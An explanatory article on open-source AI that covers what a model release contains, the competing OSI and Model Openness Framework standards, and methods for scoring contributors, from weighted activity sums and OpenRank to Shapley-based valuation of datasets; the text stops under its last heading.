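# Evaluating contributions to open-source AI and governing its release

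## What open-source AI consists of and how people contribute to it

Open-source AI is AI software, or a trained AI model, that its makers publish under terms letting anyone use, study, change and share it. The term comes from software, where programmers have for decades put their source code online and accepted fixes from strangers. Much AI research now relies on software built this way, such as the machine-learning library PyTorch. Since about 2021, companies and research groups have also put trained models online. By 2025 the Hugging Face Hub, a leading site for sharing models, held almost two million, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects.

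Governments have begun to take an interest in who contributes to open-source AI. In August 2025 China's State Council called for ways to evaluate and reward these contributions as part of national policy. To do this, policymakers must decide what counts as a contribution. Anyone who wants to regulate a release also needs to know what the developer has made available. Both are harder to determine for a model than for an ordinary program.

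### The parts of a release

An ordinary program consists of source code, which people write and can read, and an executable file that a compiler builds from it. A language model has no single equivalent of source code. Its developer collects a large body of text, cleans and filters it with one set of programs, and uses another set to train the model on the result. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. The developer then trains the model further for particular behaviour, tests it, and writes up the work. The developer can publish any of these parts and keep the rest private.

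| Part | What it contains | What a user cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Run the model on their own machines, or train it further |
| Architecture and inference code | The model's structure and the program that runs it | Get any output from the weights |
| Training recipe | Code and settings for preparing data and training | Repeat the training, or change one step and see the effect |
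| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Check what went in, or retrain without a disputed source |
| Tests | Evaluation code, test questions and results | Check the developer's scores |
| Documentation | Technical report, model card, data card | Learn the intended uses and known limits without trial and error |

Most public releases include the weights, the code to run them and some documentation. Models released this way are usually called open-weight models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term fairly strictly, requiring the developer to provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. People often call such models open source, but the *International AI Safety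 Report 2026* (2026) considers that inaccurate when the developer has withheld the training code and data.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the list of approved open-source licences, acknowledges in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) that weights alone are useful. With them, a user can run the model locally and pay only for hardware and electricity, choose among hosting companies, or fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of data) without sending that data to anyone. But the user can't trace an odd output back to its origin. The OSI cites a study of Olmo, a language model from the nonprofit Ai2, in which researchers inserted new information into the training data to see how the model memorised or forgot it. The finished weights would not have been enough for this study, which also needed the full dataset and the checkpoints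 (copies of the weights saved during training).

### Two tests of openness

The OSI's board approved the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a process that, by the account in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, involved more than 100 people from 27 countries. It is a pass-or-fail test. The Open Source Initiative starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. For those freedoms to mean anything, the developer must supply the "preferred form to make modifications", which has these elements:

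- **Data information.** Enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This covers where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, including data that nobody may share. It also includes a list of the public data and of any data that third parties supply, for a fee or otherwise, with directions for getting it.
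- **Code.** The complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under an OSI-approved licence.
- **Parameters.** The weights and other settings, under OSI-approved terms.

The same requirements apply to anyone who offers only a model or only weights. A weights file with a permissive licence is therefore not "open source weights" in the OSI's sense if it comes without the data information and training code.

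White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, chose a graded scheme. They separate openness, meaning the licence on each part, from completeness, meaning how many of the parts are there. Their framework names 17 components and sorts releases into classes, each of which includes everything in the class below:

- **Class III, Open Model:** architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card and data card.
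- **Class II, Open Tooling:** also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data, and supporting libraries.
- **Class I, Open Science:** also the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and intermediate checkpoints.

Class III is enough to build a product on. Class II also lets an outsider rerun the developer's tests and debug the code, and Class I lets them follow the model from raw data to finished weights. The classes differ only in how complete a release must be. White and colleagues are as strict as the OSI about licences, and a restriction on any required Class III component leaves the release with no class. The one exception is training datasets, which the developer must publish to reach Class I but may publish under any licence or none.

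The tests have different requirements for data. A developer who publishes all the code and a thorough description of the data, but withholds some of the data, can pass the OSI's test and get no higher than Class II.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, fails the Open Source AI Definition and falls outside the Model Openness Framework because its weights don't come under OSI-approved terms, whatever else Moonshot published with it. Moonshot presented the licence for K3's predecessor, K2, as a version of the permissive MIT licence, but the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) did not consider it open source, and K3's terms are more restrictive. Tech Policy Press also published an argument that K3 is not open source. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max is a closer case. RedMonk reports that the 27-billion-parameter version has a standard Apache licence, which the framework accepts for weights,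 while the 2.4-trillion-parameter version has commercial restrictions. The smaller version could reach Class III if Alibaba also supplies the required documents under open licences. To pass the OSI's test, it would also need the training code and data information.

Nobody enforces these labels. Developers classify their own models under the framework, and other people can file disputes. The OSI does not certify models either, although volunteers tested the draft definition on some older ones. According to the OSI's FAQ on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, and Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. BLOOM, a model from a large volunteer collaboration, would probably have passed under a different licence. Its makers published the weights, data and code, but the licence restricts certain uses.

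The weights themselves are awkward to license. White and colleagues argue that weights are data, so software licences such as Apache and MIT fit them badly. The OSI takes no position on whether copyright covers them. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for AI models, which Nvidia plans to use for several model families. Dolan (2026) submitted it to the OSI for review that August, in *For Approval*.

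### The dispute over training data

The most prominent objection to the OSI's definition is that it lets developers withhold training data. FOSS Force (2025), a news site about free software, reports that criticism began almost immediately and that some critics also objected to applying the term "open source" to AI at all.

The OSI defends its rule on technical and legal grounds. It denies that training data is a model's source code. People who modify a trained model don't necessarily go back to the original data, and the volunteers who analysed existing systems for the OSI judged the training and data-processing code more important for making modifications. The law also often lets developers train on data they may not share, such as medical records, and copyright and public-domain rules vary between countries. The OSI argues that a strict rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche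 of models trained only on open data. Under its own rule, a hospital could read the description of a dataset that can't be shared and build one with the same structure from its own patients' records.

Critics answer that this gives up what made open source useful. The forum post *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* calls the niche argument a straw man and says that demanding open data only extends what the older software definition has required for decades. A counter-proposal, *Welcome diverse approaches to training data*, describes a model as the output of source code applied to "source data". It would allow proprietary data only if users had the right and the means to modify the system to run on open data alone.

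How much the training data matters depends on which freedom one has in mind. If modifying a model mostly means fine-tuning it, weights and code are largely sufficient and the OSI's position is reasonable. But studying a model can require its training data. The Olmo experiment would have been impossible without it, and the OSI itself says that open training data is the best way to let users study a system. The OSI also says that data which developers can legally share "must be shared", but the definition's text is looser, requiring a description of the data and a list of where to find it.

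The stricter camp has not won, and few large developers meet even the looser standard. In 2025 the Open Source Initiative told its affiliates that none of the top commercial releases fitted the definition, and it planned to fix the major issues by the end of 2026. In October 2026 it held the first of its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) to discuss the definition's future. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that the G7's digital ministers have called for a shared vocabulary that drops the open/closed binary. Many users already seem to have dropped it. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, found that some users want code, data and weights, while others care mainly about what a release lets them do.

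### From bug report to release

People improve the code around a model the same way they improve other software. Suppose a program for running open models garbles Thai text. A user opens an issue, a public report giving the version, the input, and the output. Someone else reproduces the fault and traces it to the tokenizer. A contributor copies the project's files, writes a fix, adds a test that fails without it, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the official files. The project's servers run the full test suite on the proposal. A reviewer reads the changed lines and might ask about Lao, which has similar problems, and the contributor revises the fix.

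If the result is good enough, a maintainer (a person with authority to accept changes) merges it into the main version. Most users get the fix only when they upgrade to a release, which is a version of the code that a maintainer has numbered and published. A maintainer can also turn the proposal down, but the contributor is free to keep a separate copy.

Every step leaves a public record, and contribution scores, which draw on such records, favour code. Nduka, in *Fostering Inclusive Contribution Models in Open Projects*, counts any act that makes a project better as a contribution, including translation, accessibility checks, welcoming newcomers and raising money. Much of this work never passes through a pull request.

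### Why models take contributions differently

Weights don't fit this procedure. Reviewers can't tell whether a change to several billion numbers is an improvement by reading it, as they can with a few changed lines of code. Two people can fix different bugs in a program and merge both fixes, but two separately fine-tuned copies of a model remain two models. The main training run, called pre-training, is also a single, very expensive job that someone has to pay for before there is anything to improve.

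As a result, Linåker and colleagues observe, most open language models follow a "develop-then-release" pattern, with little outside collaboration before publication. After release, outsiders fine-tune the model for a language or profession, quantise it (store the weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware), or distil it into a smaller model. They also build datasets, tests and applications. The maker of a fine-tuned model usually publishes it under their own name, and the changes are not merged into the original as a bug fix would be. Earlier research that Linåker and colleagues review found that developers on Hugging Face are "nomadic", gathering around a new model and soon leaving for the next one.

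The BigScience Workshop and the newer Marin project are exceptions. BigScience, which built BLOOM, brought together more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries before and during training. But it still needed one large source of computing power, the Jean Zay supercomputer, and the French government subsidised its time there. Marin uses pull requests and public review for the research itself, so outsiders can comment on a training plan before anyone carries it out.

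Open-source AI depends heavily on a few original developers. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Hugging Face data in which about 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads. When the developers of these models withhold data and code, other people adopt their design choices by default.

### Use, control and publication

People often use the word "open" to cover several decisions at once, though different people may make them. The licence determines who may use the work. Only people with the authority to merge code or replace the weights can change the official version, and a licence doesn't grant that authority. Someone also decides when to make the work public, which is hard to reverse for weights because other people keep their copies.

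Anyone may run, alter and redistribute OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which the company released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. But OpenAI alone decides what counts as the official gpt-oss, and it alone chose the release date. BigScience, by contrast, let a thousand people help make BLOOM but restricted what users could do with it. Marin differs from both in timing, because it shares its work publicly from the first day instead of disclosing it all at once.

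## Scoring contributors from project activity

Most contribution scores begin by counting each person's issues, comments and pull requests on a site such as GitHub. The China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA), an industry body, published a voluntary "group standard" for doing so in 2023, two years before the State Council called for ways to evaluate contributors. Twenty-one organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu and East China Normal University, drafted *Information technology—Open source governance—Part 5：Open source contributor assessment model* (T/CESA 1270.5-2023). CESA intends it for rating developers' contributions, judging their abilities and managing teams.

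### Adding up events

The basic score in the standard is a weighted sum:

S = a × OI + b × IC + c × OP + d × PRR + e × MP

S is one person's score over a chosen period. Each group of capital letters stands for the number of times the person took a particular action, and each lowercase letter is a weight. An annex gives two sets of example weights for scoring university staff and students.

| Term | What it counts | Weight | Sample points | Percentage table |
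|---|---|---|---|---|
| OI | New issues opened | a | 2 | 5% |
| IC | Comments on issues | b | 1 | 10% |
| OP | Pull requests opened | c | 3 | 20% |
| PRR | Reviews of pull requests | d | 4 | 25% |
| MP | Pull requests merged | e | 5 | 40% |

A new issue is worth two comments in the point weights but only half a comment in the percentage weights. CESA doesn't explain the reversal. It leaves users of the formula to choose the weights, usually by agreement among experts.

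Suppose contributor A opens 30 pull requests in a month and maintainers merge 3 of them. With the sample points, A scores 30 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 105. Contributor B reviews 20 pull requests and writes 5 comments, and scores 20 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 85. A scores higher even though maintainers turned down or ignored nine-tenths of A's pull requests. Those 27 unmerged requests earn 81 points, nearly as many as B's total. Without credit for opening requests, A would score 15. A also scores higher with the percentage weights, 7.2 to B's 5.5.

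This kind of padding is also getting easier, since people can now mass-produce pull requests with AI. *OSS Data Analytics*, from the Chinese open-source association Kaiyuanshe, reports that GitHub's event log for 2024 has 1.75 billion entries and names AI coding tools among the reasons for the log's growth.

CESA seems to have seen part of the problem, because the standard's written description of its measures counts only pull requests that someone has "confirmed valid". But the formula omits this condition and defines OP as the number of pull requests opened. CESA also does not specify who confirms a request or by what test. If "valid" meant merged, A's score would fall to 24.

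The formula is also much narrower than the model of contribution it is meant to quantify. The model has two domains, technical and governance. The technical domain has 22 items in five groups (issues, comments, pull requests, reviews and merges). Besides simple counts, they include the priority of the bugs a person fixes, how much of their code the tests cover, how many of their lines reach a published release, and the ratio of merged changes to submitted ones, which would immediately expose A. The governance domain has eight items. Three concern a person's role in a project (founder, participant or user), and five concern publicity, such as articles written and the audience at events. The formula has no terms for the governance domain or for the quality of technical work.

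### Reading the code instead of counting commits

GitHub ranks contributors by another count, the number of commits. A commit is a saved set of changes, which can be anything from a new feature to a single corrected comma. *Who is the Real Hero?* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score called CValue that depends on what each commit does to the code.

Their program parses the code before and after a commit into syntax trees, which represent its grammatical structure, so it ignores changes to layout and comments. Renaming a variable counts a hundredth as much as a comparable real change, and deleting code counts a hundredth as much as adding it. For each function a commit alters, the program multiplies the size of the change by three numbers: how complex the function is, how central it is among the functions that call one another, and how much of it depends on the altered lines. The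 commit's score is the sum of these products.

To test CValue, Sun and colleagues had ten programmers rate 1,398 commits from ten Java projects. The rank correlation between CValue and these ratings averaged about 0.69 over the ten projects, compared with 0.59 for the number of lines changed. The raters gave low marks to commits that did not change the program's behaviour, such as those that only reformatted code. CValue is based on the assumption that such commits contribute little, so the test favours it somewhat.

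The team then ran CValue on 174 projects. They looked for developers who had made more than 1% of a project's commits but whose share of its CValue was less than a fifth of their share of commits. They found 2,282, of whom 2,050 had not changed the syntax of the Java code, and they identified 103 bots. In OpenPDF, a PDF library, the person with the most commits had made 22.17% of them but received 2.04% of the CValue.

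This person still did useful work for OpenPDF. Many of the commits updated version numbers and dependencies (other people's code that the project relies on) or merged reviewed pull requests. Maintenance was also common in the wider sample. Among 200 commits by developers with "inflated" counts, 58 changed the version of a dependency, 29 changed build scripts and 27 updated documentation. Projects need this work, and one that neglects its dependencies can end up shipping known security holes. Sun and colleagues also leave out discussion and design because, they argue, nobody can measure them properly and the code often reflects them anyway. CValue catches padded commit counts, but it gives people who maintain a project the same low score as people who pad their counts.

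### From counts to networks

A count also treats a merged fix in an abandoned hobby project the same as one in PyTorch. Network scores try to correct this with the idea behind PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. The definition is circular, but a computer can solve it by starting every page with the same score and repeating one calculation until the scores stop changing:

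PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ [PR(j) × w(j,i) / s(j)]

Here N is the number of pages and d is usually 0.85. The sum runs over every page j that links to page i, w(j,i) is the weight of that link, and s(j) is the total weight of the links going out from j. With d at 0.85, each page passes 85% of its score to the pages it links to, in proportion to the weights, and the remaining 15% is split equally among all pages.

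A network score like PageRank can be applied to open source by treating developers and projects as pages and work as links. CESA offers such a score as an alternative to its sum, with PageRank as the example. An earlier project, SourceCred, also started from PageRank. Its measure was meant to be robust enough to use for paying contributors without distorting what they did or harming the project. This is difficult because people have a reason to change their behaviour when they know how a score works and their income depends on it.

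The most widely used such score in China is OpenRank, from X-lab, a research community based at East China Normal University. (An unrelated reputation system has the same name.) Shengyu Zhao, who developed X-lab's OpenRank, published its parameters after X-lab and its partners used it to pick 99 leading Chinese developers for 2021. Zhao explains in *The algorithm model behind the open source code list* that the calculation runs month by month in three steps.

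1. **Activity.** For every developer and project, add 1 point per issue comment, 2 per new issue, 3 per pull request opened, 4 per review comment and 2 per merged pull request. Then take the square root, so that four times the points gives only twice the activity.
2. **Value.** A developer or project starts with a value of 1 in its first active month. After that, a developer carries over 50% of last month's value and gets the other 50% from the network. A project carries over 30% and gets 70% from the network.
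3. **Total.** Add up each developer's monthly values for the year.

The point values match CESA's sample except that a merge earns 2 points instead of 5. The square root narrows the gap between A and B from the earlier example, but A still scores higher. A's activity is √96, or 9.8, and B's is √85, or 9.2 (if each of B's reviews was one comment). Without the 27 unmerged requests, A's activity would be 3.9.

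### One month of OpenRank

A small case shows how value moves. A project worth 4 has two contributors, and neither works on anything else. The newcomer's value last month was 1 and the veteran's was 3. This month the newcomer opens three pull requests, which makes 9 points and an activity of 3. The veteran writes one comment, for an activity of 1. The project's value divides in the same proportion, so the newcomer receives 3 and the veteran 1:

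- Newcomer: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2
- Veteran: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

The two contributors are now tied at 2 each. If the next month is the same, the newcomer will lead by 2.5 to 1.5. The project's value depends in turn on its contributors' values, so it is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (2 + 2) = 4. This is the same as before, so the calculation is finished. In the full network, a change in one value usually alters others, and the computer has to repeat the calculation many times. The values settle because of the carry-over. A change in a project's value reaches developers at half strength and returns to projects at 70% of that, so 35% of it remains after one round trip and less than a thirty-thousandth after ten.

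Contributors may not expect their scores to depend so much on the project and the other people in it. The same three pull requests on a project worth 40 would give the newcomer 15.5 instead of 2. If a third person with an activity of 4 joined the small project, the newcomer's share would fall from 3 to 1.5 for identical work, unless the third person also made the project more valuable. OpenRank therefore measures a person's position among others and doesn't show how much good a particular fix did.

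*OpenPerf* (Bi, Han and colleagues, 2023), a paper by several of OpenRank's developers, gives figures for ten very active GitHub projects in June 2023. These include a plain activity score, which is a weighted sum without any network, so comparing it with OpenRank indicates how much the network part changes the results. The table shows where five of the projects ranked among the ten on each measure.

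| Project | Events logged | Activity score | PageRank | OpenRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant (home automation) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Nixpkgs (software packages) | 3 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| PyTorch (machine learning) | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Azure documentation | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Odoo (business software) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

PyTorch has the most logged events but ranks fifth on OpenRank. Azure's documentation ranks first on ordinary PageRank and sixth on OpenRank. Bi and colleagues present these differences as a benchmark for people who design new measures, but they have no independent ranking to show which measure is right. In this group, OpenRank mostly reproduces the ranking given by the activity score, which is a weighted sum. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.89 across all ten projects. These projects are among the busiest on GitHub, which makes them an unusual sample, and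 the network might matter more for less active projects or for individual developers.

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRank*, have since generalized the method to handle many types of node at once, with separate rules for how much value passes from one type to another and a carry-over that can differ from node to node. Alibaba and Ant Group already use OpenRank. The researchers prove that the calculation converges, and report that it does so faster than three other methods for networks with mixed types (HEAT, HGT and EdgeGFL) while adapting about as well when the network changes. These results matter to anyone computing scores for millions of accounts every month, but fast convergence doesn't make the scores fair, so they don't settle whether a developer with twice the score has contributed twice as much.

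### The Alibaba trial

The best evidence on how people respond to OpenRank comes from Alibaba. In *OpenRank Leaderboard*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2024) introduced a public ranking of contributors in seven open-source projects that the company had started. According to *From OpenRank to OpenPerf* (Wang, 2024), the researchers compared OpenRank with other metrics and surveyed developers about whether its results seemed right. They also looked for changes in project measures around the time the leaderboard began and interviewed developers about their experience.

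For the second part they used a regression discontinuity design, which fits the trend in a measure, such as monthly pull requests, before and after a given date and checks for a jump at that date. The method accounts well for slow growth that was already under way, but it can't separate the leaderboard's effect from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. According to Bi and colleagues, Alibaba rewarded developers based on their scores. If the rewards began around when the leaderboard did, a jump could come from the ranking, the rewards or both.

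OpenRank correlated positively and significantly with the older metrics, and developers endorsed its results. After the leaderboard started, existing contributors discussed issues more, submitted more pull requests and used more emoji reactions. In the interviews and project data, Zhao and colleagues found more open communication, a better atmosphere and better collaboration. Bi and colleagues add that issue comments rose the most.

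The main gap is the size of these effects. Wang reports a "noticeable" impact and Bi and colleagues a "significant rise", but neither gives a figure. Comments are also the easiest way to earn points, so a jump in comments could equally mean that contributors had started talking more or that they had started collecting points. Faster bug fixes, or newcomers who stayed longer, would be harder to fake. The agreement with older metrics is reassuring if one trusts those metrics, but it also suggests that a simpler count would have produced much the same leaderboard.

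The researchers were insiders. The conference listing for *Motivating Open Source Collaborations Through Social Network Evaluation* includes an Alibaba employee among the authors, and Zhao developed the score. Such ties are common in applied software research and are no reason to dismiss the findings. But no independent team has yet shown that an OpenRank leaderboard improves a project rather than just increasing its activity.

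### Reviews, commits and influence

In *Beyond Code Contributions*, Karim, Lu and Goggins (2026) studied, on a much larger scale, which kinds of work go with influence. They used records of about 4 million actions, from 1999 to 2024, by more than 100,000 contributors to over 150 repositories. The repositories belong to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the home of Kubernetes and other software for running data centres. The researchers linked two people whenever both had contributed to the same repository in the same quarter, gave the link more weight if the pair shared several repositories, and ran PageRank on the resulting network. "Influence" in the study means a high PageRank.

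They then tested how well counts of eight types of action predicted influence. Together the counts explained 74% of the variation. Opening pull requests was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.58, followed by review comments at 0.43 and commits at 0.38. With the other actions held fixed, a contributor one standard deviation higher in review comments is predicted to be 0.43 units higher in influence. Opening issues had almost no correlation with influence. The top 1% of contributors held about 40% of all influence.

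The result supports CESA's decision to give reviews a high weight, and it counts against GitHub-style rankings by commits alone. But the gap between 0.43 and 0.38 is small, and "influence" here doesn't depend on the quality of the reviews. Someone who reviews code in ten repositories gains links to everyone active in any of them, even if the reviews were poor. Karim and colleagues are clear that they found correlations, so reviewing might make people influential, or projects might ask already influential people to review.

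The study also reports that the correlation between reviews and influence rose from 0.52 in 1999–2003 to 0.68 in 2020–2024, while that for commits fell from 0.71 to 0.58. This shift is plausible, since projects have come to rely more on review. But the study relies mainly on GitHub logs, and GitHub didn't open until 2008, so it is unclear where the 1999–2003 figures come from. Smaller inconsistencies include a core contributor share of 3% of the network in one passage and 8% in another, and a caption that names reviews, instead of opened pull requests, as the action most correlated with influence. The broad finding that commits alone are a poor guide probably still holds, but the exact coefficients are less reliable. They also may not apply to a volunteer project or to open-source AI, because the sample consists of company-backed infrastructure projects.

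### Popular projects with few collaborators

When the list of 99 Chinese developers came out, people asked Zhao why it didn't include Evan You, the creator of the very popular web framework Vue and one of the best-known open-source developers of Chinese origin. Zhao explained that OpenRank is based on collaboration and has no data on users. Evan You maintained Vue fairly independently, so the network around the project was thin compared with those of projects where many developers are active all the time.

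The weighted sum has a more extreme form of the same gap, because neither CESA's formula nor OpenRank's activity measure has a term for commits. A solo author who commits directly to the main branch, without opening a pull request, gets no points for those changes. That author could score lower than someone who comments on a few issues, even if millions of people rely on the software.

Marti, Link and colleagues state in *How to measure the impact of your open source project* that activity metrics have no significant correlation with a project's impact. If they are right, Vue is an example of a general problem, and changing the weights in an activity score will not make it a measure of usefulness.

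Data on use would help, but it is hard to get. Even the people who run a project may not know how many users it has. Zhao considers three substitutes:

- **Stars**, which GitHub users click to bookmark a project. They cost nothing to give, and there are so many of them that adding them to the network would greatly lengthen the computation.
- **Follows** between developers. These run in one direction, so value can pile up in accounts that follow nobody and never flow out again.
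- **Dependencies**, meaning which projects build on which. Zhao thinks this the most suitable of the three. For JavaScript packages in the public npm registry it is easy to trace, but the main Java registry doesn't record which repository a package came from, and one repository may produce many packages.

The problem is serious for AI because most open language models are released only after they have been developed, which leaves little collaboration to measure. The Open Source Initiative's *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era* used OpenRank to pick 114 prominent open-source AI projects. This is a sensible way to find active software communities, such as those around agent tools and libraries, but a poor way to find the models that people use most.

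### Work that leaves no record

Mentoring is even harder to score because it may leave nothing to count, so contributors who care about their score have a reason to stop teaching. A maintainer might spend an afternoon on a video call teaching a newcomer to fix a bug. If the newcomer then opens a pull request and someone merges it, the newcomer gets 8 points under CESA's sample points and the maintainer gets none. If the maintainer had fixed the bug alone in twenty minutes, they would have earned the 8 points, but the project would still have only one person who understood that part of the code.

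CESA's governance domain could have covered such work, but its eight items don't include mentoring. They do include reading and liking posts about a project, as content consumption, probably because a website can count likes but nobody logs conversations. Karim and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own data, which omits mailing lists, chat and informal mentoring. They recommend that projects recognise mentoring and coordination explicitly.

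A project could ask mentors to log their hours, or let newcomers name the people who helped them. Both methods reveal hidden work, but they add some paperwork, and friends can use either to trade favours. Someone who knows the people involved has to judge their contributions, because project records will never be enough on their own.

### Who decides the weights

Every weighted score reflects a view about what work is worth. CESA relies on experts to agree on the weights, and small disagreements among them can change who wins. If they gave an opened pull request 2 points instead of 3, A from the earlier example would drop to 75 and lose to B's 85. If they kept that weight at 3 but gave a review 6 points instead of 4, B would win by 125 to 105. The standard doesn't explain why a review should be worth 4 points rather than 6.

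These choices affect students and staff. According to *OpenDigger* (2023), East China Normal University has awarded scholarships and staff prizes based on measured contributions since June 2022. *OpenRank contribution evaluation method and empirical study in open-source course* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied OpenRank to student assessment.

Estimating the weights from data instead of relying on experts would require someone to measure the results first. Karim and colleagues' coefficients can't serve as points, because they predict network position and describe differences in standard deviations, not the worth of one review. CESA's sample points are similar to OpenRank's, but this isn't independent support for either, since East China Normal University helped draft the standard and is also X-lab's home. Expert agreement may be the best method available. People can at least challenge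 the weights, provided that a project publishes them with its reasons and recalculates the ranking with other reasonable weights to see whether the same people stay on top.

### Several measures instead of one

The main alternative is to report separate measures instead of adding them into one score. CHAOSS (Community Health Analytics in Open Source Software), a Linux Foundation project, publishes definitions of such measures and lets each community choose the ones that fit its question. Link and Goggins, cited above, helped found it. Its starter set for judging a project's health has four measures: how long people wait for a first response, whether maintainers keep up with incoming pull requests, how often the project makes a release, and how few people account for half of the contributions. The last measure indicates how vulnerable the project is to those people leaving.

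The argument for reporting each measure separately is that a total lets a high count of one activity make up for a lack of another. Under CESA's sample points, 105 one-line comments score 105, the same as A's 30 pull requests and more than the 85 for B's month of reviewing. The separate figures show that A opened 30 pull requests, had 3 merged and reviewed none, while B reviewed 20 and opened none. A maintainer who saw these figures would probably ask A to send fewer and better requests, and might consider giving B more responsibility, neither of which the totals would suggest. Separate measures also show what a project needs, such as more reviewers when the wait for a first response is long, or training for a third person when the project depends heavily on two.

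X-lab has moved some way in this direction. *OpenDigger* (2026), a paper on the data project through which its researchers publish OpenRank, describes 20 statistical measures and 2 network measures.

Separate measures have drawbacks too. People can game each one; for example, an automatic reply shortens the measured wait for a first response unless the project excludes bots. Separate measures also don't produce a ranking, which a company with ten prizes and 500 contributors needs. Without a formula, a committee will weigh the measures by instinct, and contributors will find that harder to challenge than published weights. It is reasonable to use a total score to draw up a shortlist, as long as people who know the project then review the work itself and can add people who didn't score high enough.

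## Measuring contributions of data, models and tests

Much of the work behind an AI model leaves little or no trace in the records that activity and network scores use. A team might spend six months collecting and cleaning medical text and then upload the result in a single commit. A university that lends its computers for a training run may not appear in the repository. Developers usually release fine-tuned models without submitting pull requests.

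A project can measure a dataset's contribution by estimating how much worse the model would be without it, and a published model's contribution by counting the people who use it or build on it. Tests and computing time are harder to value because they matter only through what people do with them, but a project can at least record who used them and for what.

### What a dataset is worth

The simplest way to value a dataset is to train the model with and without it and compare the test scores. The difference between the scores is the dataset's leave-one-out value. If v(S) is the number of points a collection of datasets S adds to the model's score, and N is the full collection, the leave-one-out value of dataset i is v(N) − v(N without i).

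Suppose three people contribute datasets A, B and C. A and B are duplicates, worth 10 points alone or together, and C always adds 4, so the full collection is worth 14. Removing A doesn't lower the total because B is still there, and the same is true of removing B, so the leave-one-out values are 0, 0 and 4. The two people who supplied the most useful data get no credit, and 10 of the 14 points are not credited to anyone.

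The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves this by considering every order in which the datasets could have arrived. A dataset's value is the average number of points it adds on arrival:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of datasets, and the sum runs over every collection S that doesn't contain i, including the empty one. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the datasets in S arrive before i. With three datasets there are only six orders:

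| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **5** | **5** | **4** |

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) and *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) brought the Shapley value to machine learning. Its appeal is that it is the only formula with all four of these properties: data that never changes the score gets zero, interchangeable datasets get equal values, values for separate tests can be added together, and the values sum to the total. Leave-one-out has only the first three.

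The Shapley value of a piece of data depends on the model, the test and the other data used. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient records from 22 British health centres for predicting cancer, and Nottingham's records had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but in Nottingham the people who were later diagnosed were not significantly older than the rest. Ghorbani and Zou suspect this kind of difference explains the negative value. If so, the same records might be valuable for a model built for Nottingham, and the negative value doesn't mean the staff there did poor work.

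### Submitting the same data twice

If A's owner submits the data under two names, there are three copies. Each arrives before the other two in a third of the orders, so each is worth 3.33. A's owner then collects 6.67 instead of 5 and B's owner drops to 3.33, although the model is no better.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that no payment rule can both give every name its exact Shapley value and always prevent people from gaining by using extra names. In their proof, which involves no copying, two datasets are worth 1 point together and nothing apart, so each owner gets half. One owner then splits their dataset into two parts, both of which the model needs, and submits them under separate names. Each of the three names now gets a third, so that owner gets two-thirds.

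Burnat and Davidson address this by grouping near-identical data into clusters and valuing each cluster once. In their tests on synthetic data, this cut the payment to people who submitted copies under several names from 1.74 times the honest amount to 0.96 times. But someone still has to divide each cluster's value. In the example, A's two copies and B's data would form one cluster worth 10, and an equal split by name would again give A's owner 6.67. To prevent this, the project has to find out which names belong to the same person. It also needs to know this to catch an owner who splits a dataset into dissimilar parts, which clustering won't connect.

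*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents another way to deal with splitting, which is to value every record separately and pay each owner the sum. Spreading records across several companies then doesn't change the owner's total. This doesn't stop copying, because copying creates additional records.

Another option is the Banzhaf value, which averages what a dataset adds to every possible collection of the others, weighting each collection equally. In the example, A's owner gets 5 whether they use one name or two. But the second name still lowers B's value, to 2.5, and the values then sum to 11.5 instead of 14. If the project scales them up to distribute all 14 points, A's owner gets 6.09 and again gains from the second name.

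### Estimating value without retraining

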